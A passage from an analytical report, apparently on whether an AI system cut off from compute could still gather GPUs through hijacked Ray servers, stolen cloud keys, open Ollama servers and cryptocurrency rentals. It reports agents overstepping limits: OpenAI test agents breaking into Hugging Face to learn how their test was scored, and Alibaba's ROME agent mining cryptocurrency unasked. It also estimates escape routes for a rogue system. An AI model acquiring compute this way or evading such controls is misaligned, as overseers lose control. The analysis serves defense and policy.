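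A second campaign gives a better idea of what was in these clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a compromised cluster of more than a thousand machines, worth $3 million to $4 million a year at cloud prices. That is 34 to 46 cents an hour per machine, about a tenth of the price of renting a single A100, so most of the machines can't have had GPUs like that. Even if all of that value had come from A100s, the cluster would have had only 85 to 150 of them, or 11 to 19 eight-GPU servers.

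Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo did find A100s in other compromised clusters. Some A100s have 80 gigabytes of memory, like the H100, but others have only 40, and a copy of the trillion-parameter model would need two servers with the 40-gigabyte cards.

Oligo also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Intruders had taken over only some of these, and others were decoys set up by researchers, so the figure doesn't measure stolen compute. The campaign may have begun in September 2024, 14 months before Oligo described it. At one point its operators ranked first in a mining pool with just over 100 registered miners. Several gangs had found the same clusters and were shutting down each other's mining programs, and sometimes the owners' work, so a cut-off AI system that tried to use these clusters would have to compete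 with them.

A few hundred eight-GPU servers seems a reasonable guess for what one skilled group could hold at a time, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. That many servers would be far more than the 11 good ones on Akash, and enough to run hundreds of copies of a large model. They would be much less useful for pretraining, because they would be scattered among many owners and could disappear at any time.

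Many of the exposed servers are in commercial clouds, where the intruder controls the software but the cloud company still controls the power and the network. If that company belonged to a coalition, it could disconnect a hijacked machine as soon as it found one.

### What owners notice, and what they miss

A customer who pays by the hour would see a much larger bill if an intruder kept extra GPUs running. Eight A100s cost $24 to $32 an hour at Oligo's price, or roughly $20,000 a month. A company with a fixed number of servers would instead find its own jobs running slowly. If the servers were in its own building, it might also notice the heat and the electricity use, since eight H100s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as four electric heaters.

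Mining causes similar signs on ordinary computers. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil note that it slows them down, raises electricity bills and wears out the hardware, and The Hacker News reports that aggressive mining often makes the victim's system unstable. Yet intruders kept control of some of the ShadowRay machines for seven months or more, so owners evidently miss many such signs.

Running a large AI model on a hijacked server would be easier to notice than mining. On one of the GPUs that Lumelsky and Elbaz examined, 23.9 gigabytes of memory were in use, which on an 80-gigabyte A100 would leave more than half free for the owner's work. A trillion-parameter model would fill nearly all the memory of an eight-GPU server, so the owner's AI jobs would fail to start. The attacker would also have to download the model first, and 500 gigabytes takes more than an hour at one gigabit per second, whereas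 mining software is tiny.

Mining also tolerates the loss of machines much better than AI workloads do. If a hijacked computer goes offline, other members of the pool take over the remaining guesses, and the operator still gets paid for work already done. An AI model on a single server would lose its current conversations and have to load again elsewhere, which is tolerable for a system with many separate copies. But a model split among several servers stops if any one of them goes offline. A training run can lose hours of work unless it regularly saves its progress elsewhere, and each full save of a trillion-parameter model is about 16,000 gigabytes.

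The machines in a mining botnet often depend on a central server. SecurityBrief described in 2025 how researchers disabled one such server and cut the entire botnet's mining speed from 3.3 million guesses per second to zero. Separate copies of an AI system might avoid this weakness, because each could work without central instructions. But they would still need to find replacement servers and obtain the weights, and defenders could try to block both.

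### If the intruder is a capable AI

Criminals' results may be a poor guide to what an advanced AI system could do. A system that is good at finding software weaknesses could search for them day and night, and every server it gained could run another copy to continue the search. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and that OpenAI took about a week to find out. The agents were trying to learn how a program scored their test, and Forlini does not mention them gaining any lasting compute from the attack.

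Finding weaknesses is only half of what determines how many servers such a system would have. If it gains them at a steady rate:

servers held ≈ servers gained per day × average number of days it keeps each one

The botnet that Kapko describes gained about 19 servers a day. Suppose a tenth of those had enough GPU memory for a large model, which is probably generous. An intruder that gained two suitable servers a day and kept each for seven months would hold about 400. If defenders found each server within three days, the intruder would hold six, and a system ten times as good at breaking in would hold only 60.

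The coalition's best hope is therefore to shorten the time, and it would be well placed to do so. Stolen mining power costs its victims some money, and few organizations search hard for it, but a dangerous AI system at large would be an emergency for every member. The members could use AI to search for intrusions and repair weaknesses, and they could run it on most of the world's compute, while the dangerous system would have only what it had stolen. Some of them already cooperate in this kind of work. The U.S. Justice Department thanked Amazon, Google and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, for their help with the March 2026 operation.

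Spamhaus, which tracks online threats, counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, down 30 percent from 21,425 in the previous six months. The number had grown by about a quarter in each of the two periods before that. The drop is some evidence that defenders were doing better, but it does not necessarily mean fewer machines were hijacked, because a single control server can manage a handful of devices or a million. The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. Kapko's botnet of 3,400 servers was growing during some of the same months.

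Ray's history is more discouraging for defenders. The weakness behind both ShadowRay campaigns had been public since 2023, and attackers were still using it in November 2025, when far more servers were exposed than before. AI can help find such weaknesses, but a company can still ignore the warning. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that attackers were already using AI as well, to write their programs.

Cloud companies could disconnect suspicious machines without waiting for negligent owners to act. This would interrupt some innocent customers' work. The companies would be unlikely to accept that just to stop a few miners, but they might in an emergency. They could not disconnect servers that universities and businesses keep in their own buildings, so the coalition would have to persuade each owner to check their machines, or ask internet providers and governments to cut off the owners who refused.

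## Stolen accounts and keys for hosted AI models

An intruder can also use someone else's computing power without taking over a machine. Most companies that use AI pay a cloud company or a model's developer for each request, and their software identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the service, and the bill goes to the key's owner. In May 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). The term now covers any use of stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at someone else's expense.

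A stolen key for a hosted model only lets the thief exchange text with the model. The provider decides which weights its chips run, so a cut-off AI system could use the key to get work out of another company's model but not to run itself, unless it were a copy of a model still on sale. A coalition would presumably have that model withdrawn first.

A stolen cloud account can be more useful, because if it has permission to rent GPUs, the thief can load any weights onto them. But the GPUs still belong to the cloud company, which is likely to be in the coalition.

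Some companies and hobbyists run a model on their own server and leave it open to the internet. A stranger might be able to run their own model weights on such a server if it has enough memory, and the server may be in a home or office that no cloud company controls.

### What the stolen access would be worth in GPUs

The best-known figure for LLMjacking, a loss of more than $46,000 a day, comes from Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, Sysdig's first report on the subject. Sysdig had caught thieves testing stolen credentials against ten AI services, including one that offered Anthropic's Claude 2. The thieves were only checking what the credentials could do, so nobody received a bill of that size. Brucato calculated the worst case, in which a thief used the full allowance of 500,000 tokens a minute in four cloud regions at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

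500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

At Akash's November 2026 price of $2.73 an hour, an H100 costs about $65.50 a day. The $46,080 would rent about 700 H100s for a day, or 88 servers with eight each.

The stolen service would need much less hardware than its list price suggests, because the price also has to cover research, staff and profit. The four allowances add up to about 33,000 tokens per second. Claude 2's size is not public, but a dense trillion-parameter model could process that many on about 84 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed. At 10 percent, which may be more realistic when a model is mostly generating text, it would need about 340. The list price therefore overstates the hardware by a factor of two to eight, and by more if the model is sparse.

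Later thefts led to real charges. Sysdig reported in late 2024 that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that its security business, Mandiant, investigated in 2026. Charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

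The theft with the fullest public account happened to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 someone stole a key for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money, but it also had no growing bill to notice. The developer offered no way to cap spending on such a key. METR's own tests use so many tokens and produce so many error messages that the extra use did not stand out. METR eventually noticed the theft and told the developer, whose monitoring had apparently not caught it.

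The table converts these charges into H100s at Akash's price.

| Case | Charge | H100s the same money would rent |
|---|---|---|
| Brucato's worst case, 2024 | $46,080 a day | 700 |
| Sysdig's reported victim, 2024 | $30,000 in three hours | 3,700 for three hours |
| METR, March 2026 | about $600,000 in three weeks | 440 for three weeks |
| Mandiant's cases, highest daily charges | over $100,000 in a day | 1,500 for a day |
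| Mandiant's cases, highest totals | about $1 million | 500 for a month |

These are large sums by the standards of computer crime. The botnet of half a million servers described earlier earned its operators about $7 per machine, so METR's one key was worth as much at list price as 85,000 of those machines earned. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to put LLMjacking ahead of cryptojacking from now on.

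### The market for stolen access

A cut-off system could buy stolen access instead of stealing it. Morin (2026) argues in *LLMjacking*, another Sysdig article, that buyers no longer need any technical skill.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one such business. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers and recorded who tried to use them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys logged 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel linked some of this activity to a website that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at a 40 to 60 percent discount and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

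The 35,000 sessions were attempts against decoys, so they measure how hard people were looking for open servers, not how much compute they got. Some may have nothing to do with the website. By late January, 60 percent of the attacks on the decoys came from a separate campaign, which was mainly looking for ways into companies' internal systems.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a far lower price. One service in Google's investigation offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim's costs rose to almost $1 million. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used, so companies with cloud accounts can be victims even if they don't use AI at all.

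Stolen access has already helped people get around a small-scale form of withholding, in which AI providers ban some users for breaking their rules and do not serve certain countries under sanctions. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found that both banned users and people in sanctioned countries were getting stolen access. However, the providers were not searching for each of these customers the way a coalition would search for a dangerous system. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that prices for stolen access on criminal markets more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand has grown faster than supply.

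### GPUs on a victim's cloud account

Most of the reported thefts involve hosted models, but a few thieves have sought access to computing hardware. National CIO Review describes an intruder who used a leaked credential to start AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud account and then tried to get more GPUs.

Google also suspects a China-linked espionage group of installing an openly published model in cloud accounts it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the model used the victims' computing power and that commercial AI companies could not see it. This is the closest known example of what a cut-off system would need to do, since the intruders chose the weights. The same group had earlier kept its access to some research networks for more than a year, though nobody has reported how long the model ran or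 how large it was. Like METR, the victims were organizations of a kind that normally uses a lot of computing power, which makes additional use harder to notice.

A stolen cloud account may not get a thief many GPUs, because cloud companies limit how many each customer can rent, and in a shortage like that of early 2026 none may be free. But a thief can run up a huge bill for a hosted model within hours, because the provider has already loaded the model onto thousands of chips. To get the same value from rented GPUs, the thief would have to find hundreds free at once.

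### Model servers left open to the internet

Privately run servers would be the hardest part of LLMjacking for a coalition to reach. Many of them use Ollama, a free program for running openly published models. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports that scans over 293 days found 175,108 Ollama machines open to the internet in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared regularly, and 5,000 of the more capable ones were available 87 percent of the time on average.

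Most of these machines seem to be modest. The most common models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the model files that SentinelLABS saw use 4-bit formats. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 7 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. If each of the 23,000 regular machines had an average gaming GPU capable of the 25 trillion operations per second assumed earlier, together they would match the rated speed of about 580 H100s. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the machines may have no GPU. They would also have all the problems of home computers if they had to share one large model, so very few would be usable for running the trillion-parameter system.

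In June 2026 Sysdig watched a person use someone else's open Ollama server to power a program for breaking into computers. Michael Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, explains that the model made the decisions at each stage of an attack, from identifying a target's software to searching captured files for passwords. The program was unfinished, and its author improved it during the first session of eight and a half hours. Its targets were all practice machines on private networks, and Clark allows that the purpose may have been legitimate, although using the server without permission was not.

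The recorded sessions lasted about 15 hours in total, which would cost only $41 on a rented H100. The program requested open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, plus three commercial models that an Ollama server could not have supplied. The case shows that small amounts of borrowed compute can support automated hacking, which an AI system might then use to get better hardware. It doesn't show that open servers could support a large AI system.

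### What a coalition could cancel

The provider of a hosted model can cancel a stolen key in seconds, and every request made with the key passes through the provider's own machines. The provider can also limit the damage beforehand with spending caps and limits on each model, both of which Google recommends to customers, according to Sugue. A cap of $1,000 a day on METR's key would have reduced the three-week theft from $600,000 to at most $21,000. A coalition could make caps compulsory for every customer.

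A provider can't always tell from the requests it sees who sent them. A cut-off system asking for help with a program might look like any other customer, especially if it bought access through a reseller that mixes many buyers' requests. But if the provider finds the stolen key, it can cancel the key for all of those buyers without identifying the system among them.

Cloud companies have similar power over rented GPUs, but resetting the victim's password would not be enough. Ticong points out that machines an intruder has already started keep running after a reset. A company would therefore have to check which machines each customer had knowingly started. If it rented out a million GPUs in servers of eight, it would have 125,000 servers to check. It would have far fewer customers to contact, because large customers rent thousands at a time.

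Open Ollama servers are different because nobody can turn them all off. SentinelLABS found 175,108 of them by scanning the internet, and a coalition could do the same. It traced about a third to the largest cloud companies and another third to home and telecom networks, but could not classify 16 percent. As with hijacked servers in private buildings, shutting them down would depend on their owners and internet providers, but only a few have enough memory for a large model, so a coalition would have a short list to work through.

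METR's two incidents in 2026 suggest that a warning helps. In March, with no warning, METR took three weeks to find a thief who was using almost $29,000 worth of credits a day. In May, after a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. The attackers, who may have wanted access to leading AI models, apparently got no private data.

### The days before the coalition acts

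Those three weeks are the main reason to take stolen access seriously. A coalition could not respond until someone discovered that a dangerous system was running elsewhere and the coalition's members agreed on what to do. Until then, the system would face only the ordinary defenses that failed to stop these thefts.

If an AI had a cloud account on which it could spend as much as METR's thief did, and could find the GPUs, it could rent about 54 servers with eight H100s each at Akash's price. That would be enough to run 54 copies of a trillion-parameter model for three weeks. A single copy would cost $524 a day, which a large organization might easily overlook. The copies could spend that time earning money, looking for other hardware or sending the weights elsewhere, and some of the results would remain after the AI lost the account.

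A key for hosted models would be less useful, but it could still provide a lot of labor. At the average price in Brucato's calculation, $600,000 buys 37.5 billion tokens, enough to run about 400 conversations nonstop for three weeks at 50 tokens per second each. The system could also resell the access. At the discounts Cohen and Fogel found, reselling all $600,000 worth would bring in $240,000 to $360,000, and the system would still have that money after the provider canceled the key.

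Replacing a canceled key is also fairly easy while the criminal market is working normally. Cohen and Fogel found that attempts to use an exposed server began within hours after it appeared in public scans, so resellers probably have a steady supply of new victims. In an emergency, providers could require every customer to replace its keys and confirm its identity. That would disrupt a great deal of legitimate business, and small providers would have to take part as well as large ones.

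## Renting data-center GPUs with cryptocurrency

A cut-off AI system with money, for example from reselling stolen access, could rent GPUs like any other customer. It could not open a bank account in its own name, but it could hold cryptocurrency, because a blockchain lets any person or program with an account's secret key spend what is in the account.

### What paying without a bank changes

Only some sellers of GPU time accept cryptocurrency. Akash takes it directly, but Vast.ai takes it through Coinbase or Crypto.com, two large companies that a government could order to refuse a payment.

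A data center's owner needs ordinary money for electricity, staff and loans, so they must eventually sell the coins, usually at an exchange that has a bank and checks its customers. Most blockchains are public, so investigators can often trace coins from a known theft to whoever received them, and an owner who accepted such coins might have trouble selling them. Paying in cryptocurrency therefore avoids the buyer's bank but still involves the seller's. The seller also still has a building, a power connection and a legal address.

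Many payments use stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for a dollar each. The company can freeze the tokens in any account, so it is another business that a coalition could ask for help.

The largest cryptocurrency theft in history tested this power in 2026. Hackers took $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes the theft to North Korea and reports that most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. Circle and Tether, the two biggest stablecoin issuers, then froze $823 million and more than $1.5 billion of the stolen money, respectively, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026).

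TRM Labs puts the total frozen at nearly $2.7 billion, or 42 percent of what the hackers took. The Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over one blockchain network, froze part of that, so even a network without an owner may have people who can intervene. But the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. A coalition might likewise freeze a large part of a rich AI system's money and still leave it enough to rent a great many GPUs.

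### What a GPU costs in late 2026

GPU time has no single market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October average of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies and a median of $3.53 for 36 advertised prices. The $2.74 average is almost exactly Akash's average bid a month later, but it gives more weight to large customers, who can negotiate. A newcomer renting one server would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

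Rental prices also change quickly. The price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to data from the trading platform Ornn that 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news article. A chip released in 2022 would normally get cheaper as newer ones arrive, but customers who could not get enough newer chips were renting H100s instead.

Published rental prices for the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, differ widely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an index price of $7.19 in November, down from $7.72 at the end of October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for November 28. This is about 50% higher than the November index price, so the two figures probably measure different kinds of rental.

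| Chip | Price per hour | Date in 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | October 16 | completed rentals |
| H100 | $3.53 | October 12–18 | median advertised price |
| H100 | $3.28 | September 7 | Ornn |
| H200 | $4.56 | September 7 | Ornn |
| B200 | $6.75 | September 7 | Ornn |
| B200 | $9.52 | November 28 | implied price |
| B300 | $7.19 | November | index price |
| B300 | $10.85 | November 28 | implied price |

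Running a large model on the newer chips can cost about the same as running it on older ones. Four B200s have a little more memory than eight H100s, so they could hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples. At Ornn's September prices, the four B200s would cost $27 an hour and the eight H100s about $26.

### A shortage that favors known customers

A system with enough money might still find nothing to rent. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, only eight servers' worth, and half the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers were bidding $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud, even though Amazon could take the GPUs back at any time. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

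Prices were still rising in autumn. Nebius, a specialist cloud company based in the Netherlands, raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026).

Most GPU time is sold through long contracts rather than by the hour. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers sign contracts of four or five years, often for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Smaller companies sign for one to three years, and hourly customers get much of what is left. Cloud companies like long contracts because they can borrow against them, and during the shortage they could choose their customers and ask for more money in advance.

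Suppose a buyer wanted to rent 24,000 GPUs for five years at $4 an hour each, a modest hypothetical price. The contract would be worth $4.2 billion, with about $840 million due upfront if the advance payment were 20 percent. A lender would want to know who had signed the contract. An anonymous buyer with cryptocurrency might be able to make the advance payment, but the lender would have little assurance that the other 80 percent would be paid.

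A coalition looking for a large training run could concentrate on a few big accounts, but a system renting one server would be among many small customers. Dogan's *Top 70+ Cloud GPU Providers* cites card-payment data in which RunPod had 27.7 percent of GPU-cloud customers but only 0.5 percent of the spending. CoreWeave, the largest specialist, had 35.4 percent of the customers and 50.8 percent of the spending, so its average customer in this data spent about 80 times as much as RunPod's.

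The checks on small customers don't seem very demanding, either. Amazon requires approval before a customer can rent most kinds of GPU, and Dogan's team got approval for every type of H100 and A100 within a day. A known company with a payment history presumably gets approval more easily than an unknown buyer, but the check is partly meant to ration scarce machines.

Subletting adds to the difficulty. SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided up their rented clusters and rented out the parts during the shortage.

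### What a budget buys

The number of GPUs a budget can rent is:

GPUs = budget ÷ (price per GPU-hour × hours)

A month has about 730 hours and a year 8,760. The table uses the two October prices for an H100 and a round figure of $3, which falls between them.

| Budget | GPUs at $2.74 | GPUs at $3 | GPUs at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a month | 500 | 457 | 388 |
| $39 million a year | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
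| $2 billion a year | 83,000 | 76,000 | 65,000 |
| $2.4 billion a year | 100,000 | 91,000 | 78,000 |
| $7.4 billion a year | 308,000 | 282,000 | 239,000 |

At the lowest price, $1 million a month would pay for 62 servers of eight H100s, and each server could run a copy of the trillion-parameter model. The same amount would cover the about 200 closely connected GPUs needed for standard post-training of such a model, if someone would rent them out together.

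The bottom row is the amount North Korean groups stole in the first ten months of 2026, according to TRM Labs. It was 85 percent of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks worldwide. The $2.4 billion is what the Binance hackers still held out of the issuers' reach. Without the Binance theft, the North Korean total for 2026 would have been about $1 billion, so the amount in the $2 billion row would be a very good year even for the most successful cryptocurrency thieves.

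Their income is also extremely uneven. TRM Labs counts 100 thefts since 2017, worth $12.8 billion, and five of them account for $9.1 billion. The other 95 averaged $39 million each (second row of the table). An AI system that stole that much once could rent 1,300 to 1,600 H100s for a year if it could spend all the money. Thieves usually can't, because funds get frozen and buyers want a discount on coins that investigators are tracing.

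Even the whole $7.4 billion would rent at most 308,000 H100s, too few to make the thief a leading AI developer. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and has surely added more since. The $2.4 billion would rent less than 6 percent of OpenAI's 2025 total.

However, a pretraining run is cheaper than this comparison suggests. The dense trillion-parameter run in the earlier examples takes about 42 million GPU-hours, which would cost $115 million at $2.74 an hour, and the sparse version would cost about $6 million. These figures exclude the experiments that precede a successful run, but a system with a few hundred million dollars could plausibly afford those too. The harder problem would be finding 20,000 connected GPUs for three months, in a market where SemiAnalysis struggled to find 64. Trying to rent 83,000 would also push up the price, so the larger numbers in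 the table are upper limits.

### AI systems that have made money

A system that earned more than it cost to run would not need to steal anything. A server with eight H100s costs about $22 an hour at the October price for completed rentals, which is less than many freelance programmers charge, and it can work on several jobs at once. If every copy earned twice its rent, a month's surplus would pay for a second copy for a month, and the number of copies could double monthly. One copy would become about a thousand in ten months if there were enough customers and enough servers to rent, though the documented cases fall far short of this.

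The closest thing to an AI taking compute for its own purposes happened while Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a security system flagged unusual traffic from the training servers, which the developers traced to the agent. Without being asked, it had opened a connection to an outside machine and, separately, used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The developers think the behavior was a side effect of reinforcement learning, during which the agent could try almost any command.

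ROME did not pay for its own computing. Alibaba supplied the servers, GPUs, software tools and internet connection, and the developers did not report how much the agent mined or whether it could have spent the coins. Mining would also be a bad way to pay rent, because if an H100 could mine coins worth more than the $2.74 an hour it rents for, its owner would mine instead of renting it out. Mining helps only when someone else pays for the hardware and electricity, as in cryptojacking.

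A chatbot called Truth Terminal received far more money, but mostly as gifts. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. Later that year an anonymous person created a joke cryptocurrency based on its posts, and fans sent the chatbot enough tokens to make its holdings worth more than $1 million on paper. The case shows that people will give money to an AI they find entertaining, which might help a cut-off system with admirers. But it is weak evidence that an AI could manage the money without help, because Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, ran the system, reviewed its posts and looked after the money.

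Anthropic researchers tested a more direct source of income in December 2025. They had AI agents look for weaknesses in simulated copies of 2,849 recently published blockchain programs, so nobody lost money. The agents found two new weaknesses worth $3,694, and running one of the models, GPT-5, across all the programs cost $3,476. The difference of $218 would rent a server with eight H100s for about ten hours. Models have since improved a great deal and cost less to run, so an agent today might well make a better profit, although defenders can run the same search first.

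In all three cases, people chose and paid for the hardware, so none of these systems rented a server with money it had earned. Software can already order a GPU on Akash, so a system that holds cryptocurrency could easily rent one, but earning a steady income looks harder.

### Who has to check the customer

Laws against money laundering require banks and most cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers. Cloud companies in the United States have had no such general duty. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not finalized the rule two years later. Sanctions law forbids dealing with certain people and countries, so companies have a reason to check, but a customer who gives a plausible name can often rent a server without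 proving who they are.

On November 19, 2026, a rule took effect that requires some data centers to check certain customers much more closely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued the rule. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centers to get around the existing controls.

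Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing to certain customers. These are companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The rule covers chips under US export controls anywhere in the world, including chips already in place when a data center starts serving such customers. Data centers that were already serving them before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

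The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is therefore about 95 servers with eight H100s each, or fewer with newer chips. Renting 95 H100 servers would cost about $1.5 million a month at the October price. The limit applies to the combined total across data centers networked to work as one, so splitting a job between them does not avoid it.

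The rule is most useful to coordinated withholding as a precedent. A data center in Malaysia that takes cryptocurrency from a customer in a third country is still subject to American law if it uses American-controlled chips. The rule also requires operators to learn who ultimately owns their large customers, which is much of the information a coalition would need.

But as written, the rule would do little against a cut-off AI. The system would have no headquarters or parent company, so the rule would not apply unless a company from one of the listed countries was renting for it. The threshold is also set for training runs and big commercial services. A single server is about a hundredth of the threshold, and even the 500 GPUs that $1 million a month could rent fall below it. A coalition would need a rule with no minimum size, and every small provider would have to apply it.

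Intermediaries are a problem for the existing rule too. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times. Checking only the first company named on the contract would not reveal such an arrangement.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

Losing access to rented chips could slow even a well-funded AI developer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has usually released a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times.

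The forecast comes from unnamed people, and Moonshot may have reasons to make the rule look harmful, such as winning an exemption. The timing would make sense if overseas chips supplied about half of the computing behind each new model, but the company has not published that share. The forecast is also for a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licenses and does not cover smaller rentals.

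Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already fallen behind schedule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule had been in effect for only a week, and American companies had already slowed the work by making it harder to train other models on their models' answers. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

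Moonshot was short of chips even before the rule. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it could not keep up with demand, according to Shen (2026), *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. A company with paying customers waiting could not get enough computing power to serve them all, so it is hard to believe that an anonymous buyer could rent tens of thousands of GPUs with cryptocurrency.

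Moonshot forecasts a delay of six months or more per model if it loses its overseas rentals, but it would still have data centers in China, a staff and legal suppliers. A cut-off system would have none of these, so losing its rented chips could end its training altogether. A chip shortage is less of a threat to running a model. Moonshot turned away new subscribers but did not have to shut down Kimi K3, and a cut-off system with no subscribers could keep running on a single server if it could keep paying the $22 an hour.

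## What the sources add up to, and whether it defeats withholding

A cut-off AI system could rent a few servers, break into others and borrow supporters' gaming computers, all at the same time. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that policy debates needed a precise estimate of how much compute people could pool from consumer GPUs and smaller data centers. There is still too little evidence for a precise estimate, but enough for a rough range.

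The table estimates how much compute, in H100-equivalents, one system could hold at one time in late 2026. The low figures assume that the system has little money and the coalition reacts quickly. The high figures assume a rich and capable system that faces only the defenses that failed in the cases described earlier. An "m" marks a figure based on a measurement, and an "a" marks one that depends mainly on assumptions.

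| Source | Low | High | Cost to the system | Likely life | Use for a trillion-parameter model | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented data-center GPUs | 64 (a) | 5,000 (a) | $2.74 to $3.53 per GPU-hour | months, while it keeps paying | inference; training if it gets large connected blocks | sellers and their data centers |
| Hijacked GPU servers | 48 (a) | 3,200 (a) | no rent | 3 days to 7 months | inference; generating attempts for post-training | owners and cloud companies not noticing |
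| Stolen cloud accounts | 8 (a) | 440 (a) | the victim pays | hours to 3 weeks | inference; perhaps post-training | the cloud company |
| Home computers | 13 (m) | 750 (a) | electricity, about $22 a month per card | months, with machines coming and going | slow inference | supporters |
| Open model servers | 0 (a) | 580 (a) | nothing | days to months | almost none | owners and internet providers |
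| Household botnets | 0 (a) | 100 (a) | nothing | months | none | control servers |
| Total | 133 | 10,070 | | | | |

Nearly everything here is an assumption, including the two numbers that make up most of the high total. The low figure for rentals is the 64 GPUs that SemiAnalysis struggled to find in early 2026. The high figure is about half the data-center GPUs that Akash, Vast.ai and io.net might list together. Renting that many would cost $120 million to $155 million a year, three or four times what North Korea takes in an average cryptocurrency theft, excluding the five largest.

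The figures for hijacked servers come from the earlier example of an intruder that gains two suitable machines a day and keeps each for three days or seven months. The high figure treats every GPU as an H100, although many would be slower. The high figure for stolen accounts converts METR's loss into GPU rent, which assumes that the system finds an account that can rent GPUs and allows equally large charges.

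The low figure for home computers is Folding@home's speed in October 2025. The high figure is the combined speed of 30,000 average gaming GPUs, one for each device the project had before the pandemic. It leaves out ordinary processors because they add little. Kryś and colleagues calculate that GPUs supplied about 94 percent of Folding@home's speed at its peak.

Marketplaces and cryptocurrency rentals share a row because they often sell time on the same machines. Covenant-72B's training network has no row because most of its chips were probably in commercial data centers and so are already counted in the first row. The network had about 195 B200s at a time, equivalent to more than 400 H100s.

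The high total is about a two-thousandth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. It is a tenth of what one site, Colossus 1, had in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since around that time.

### Copies of the model

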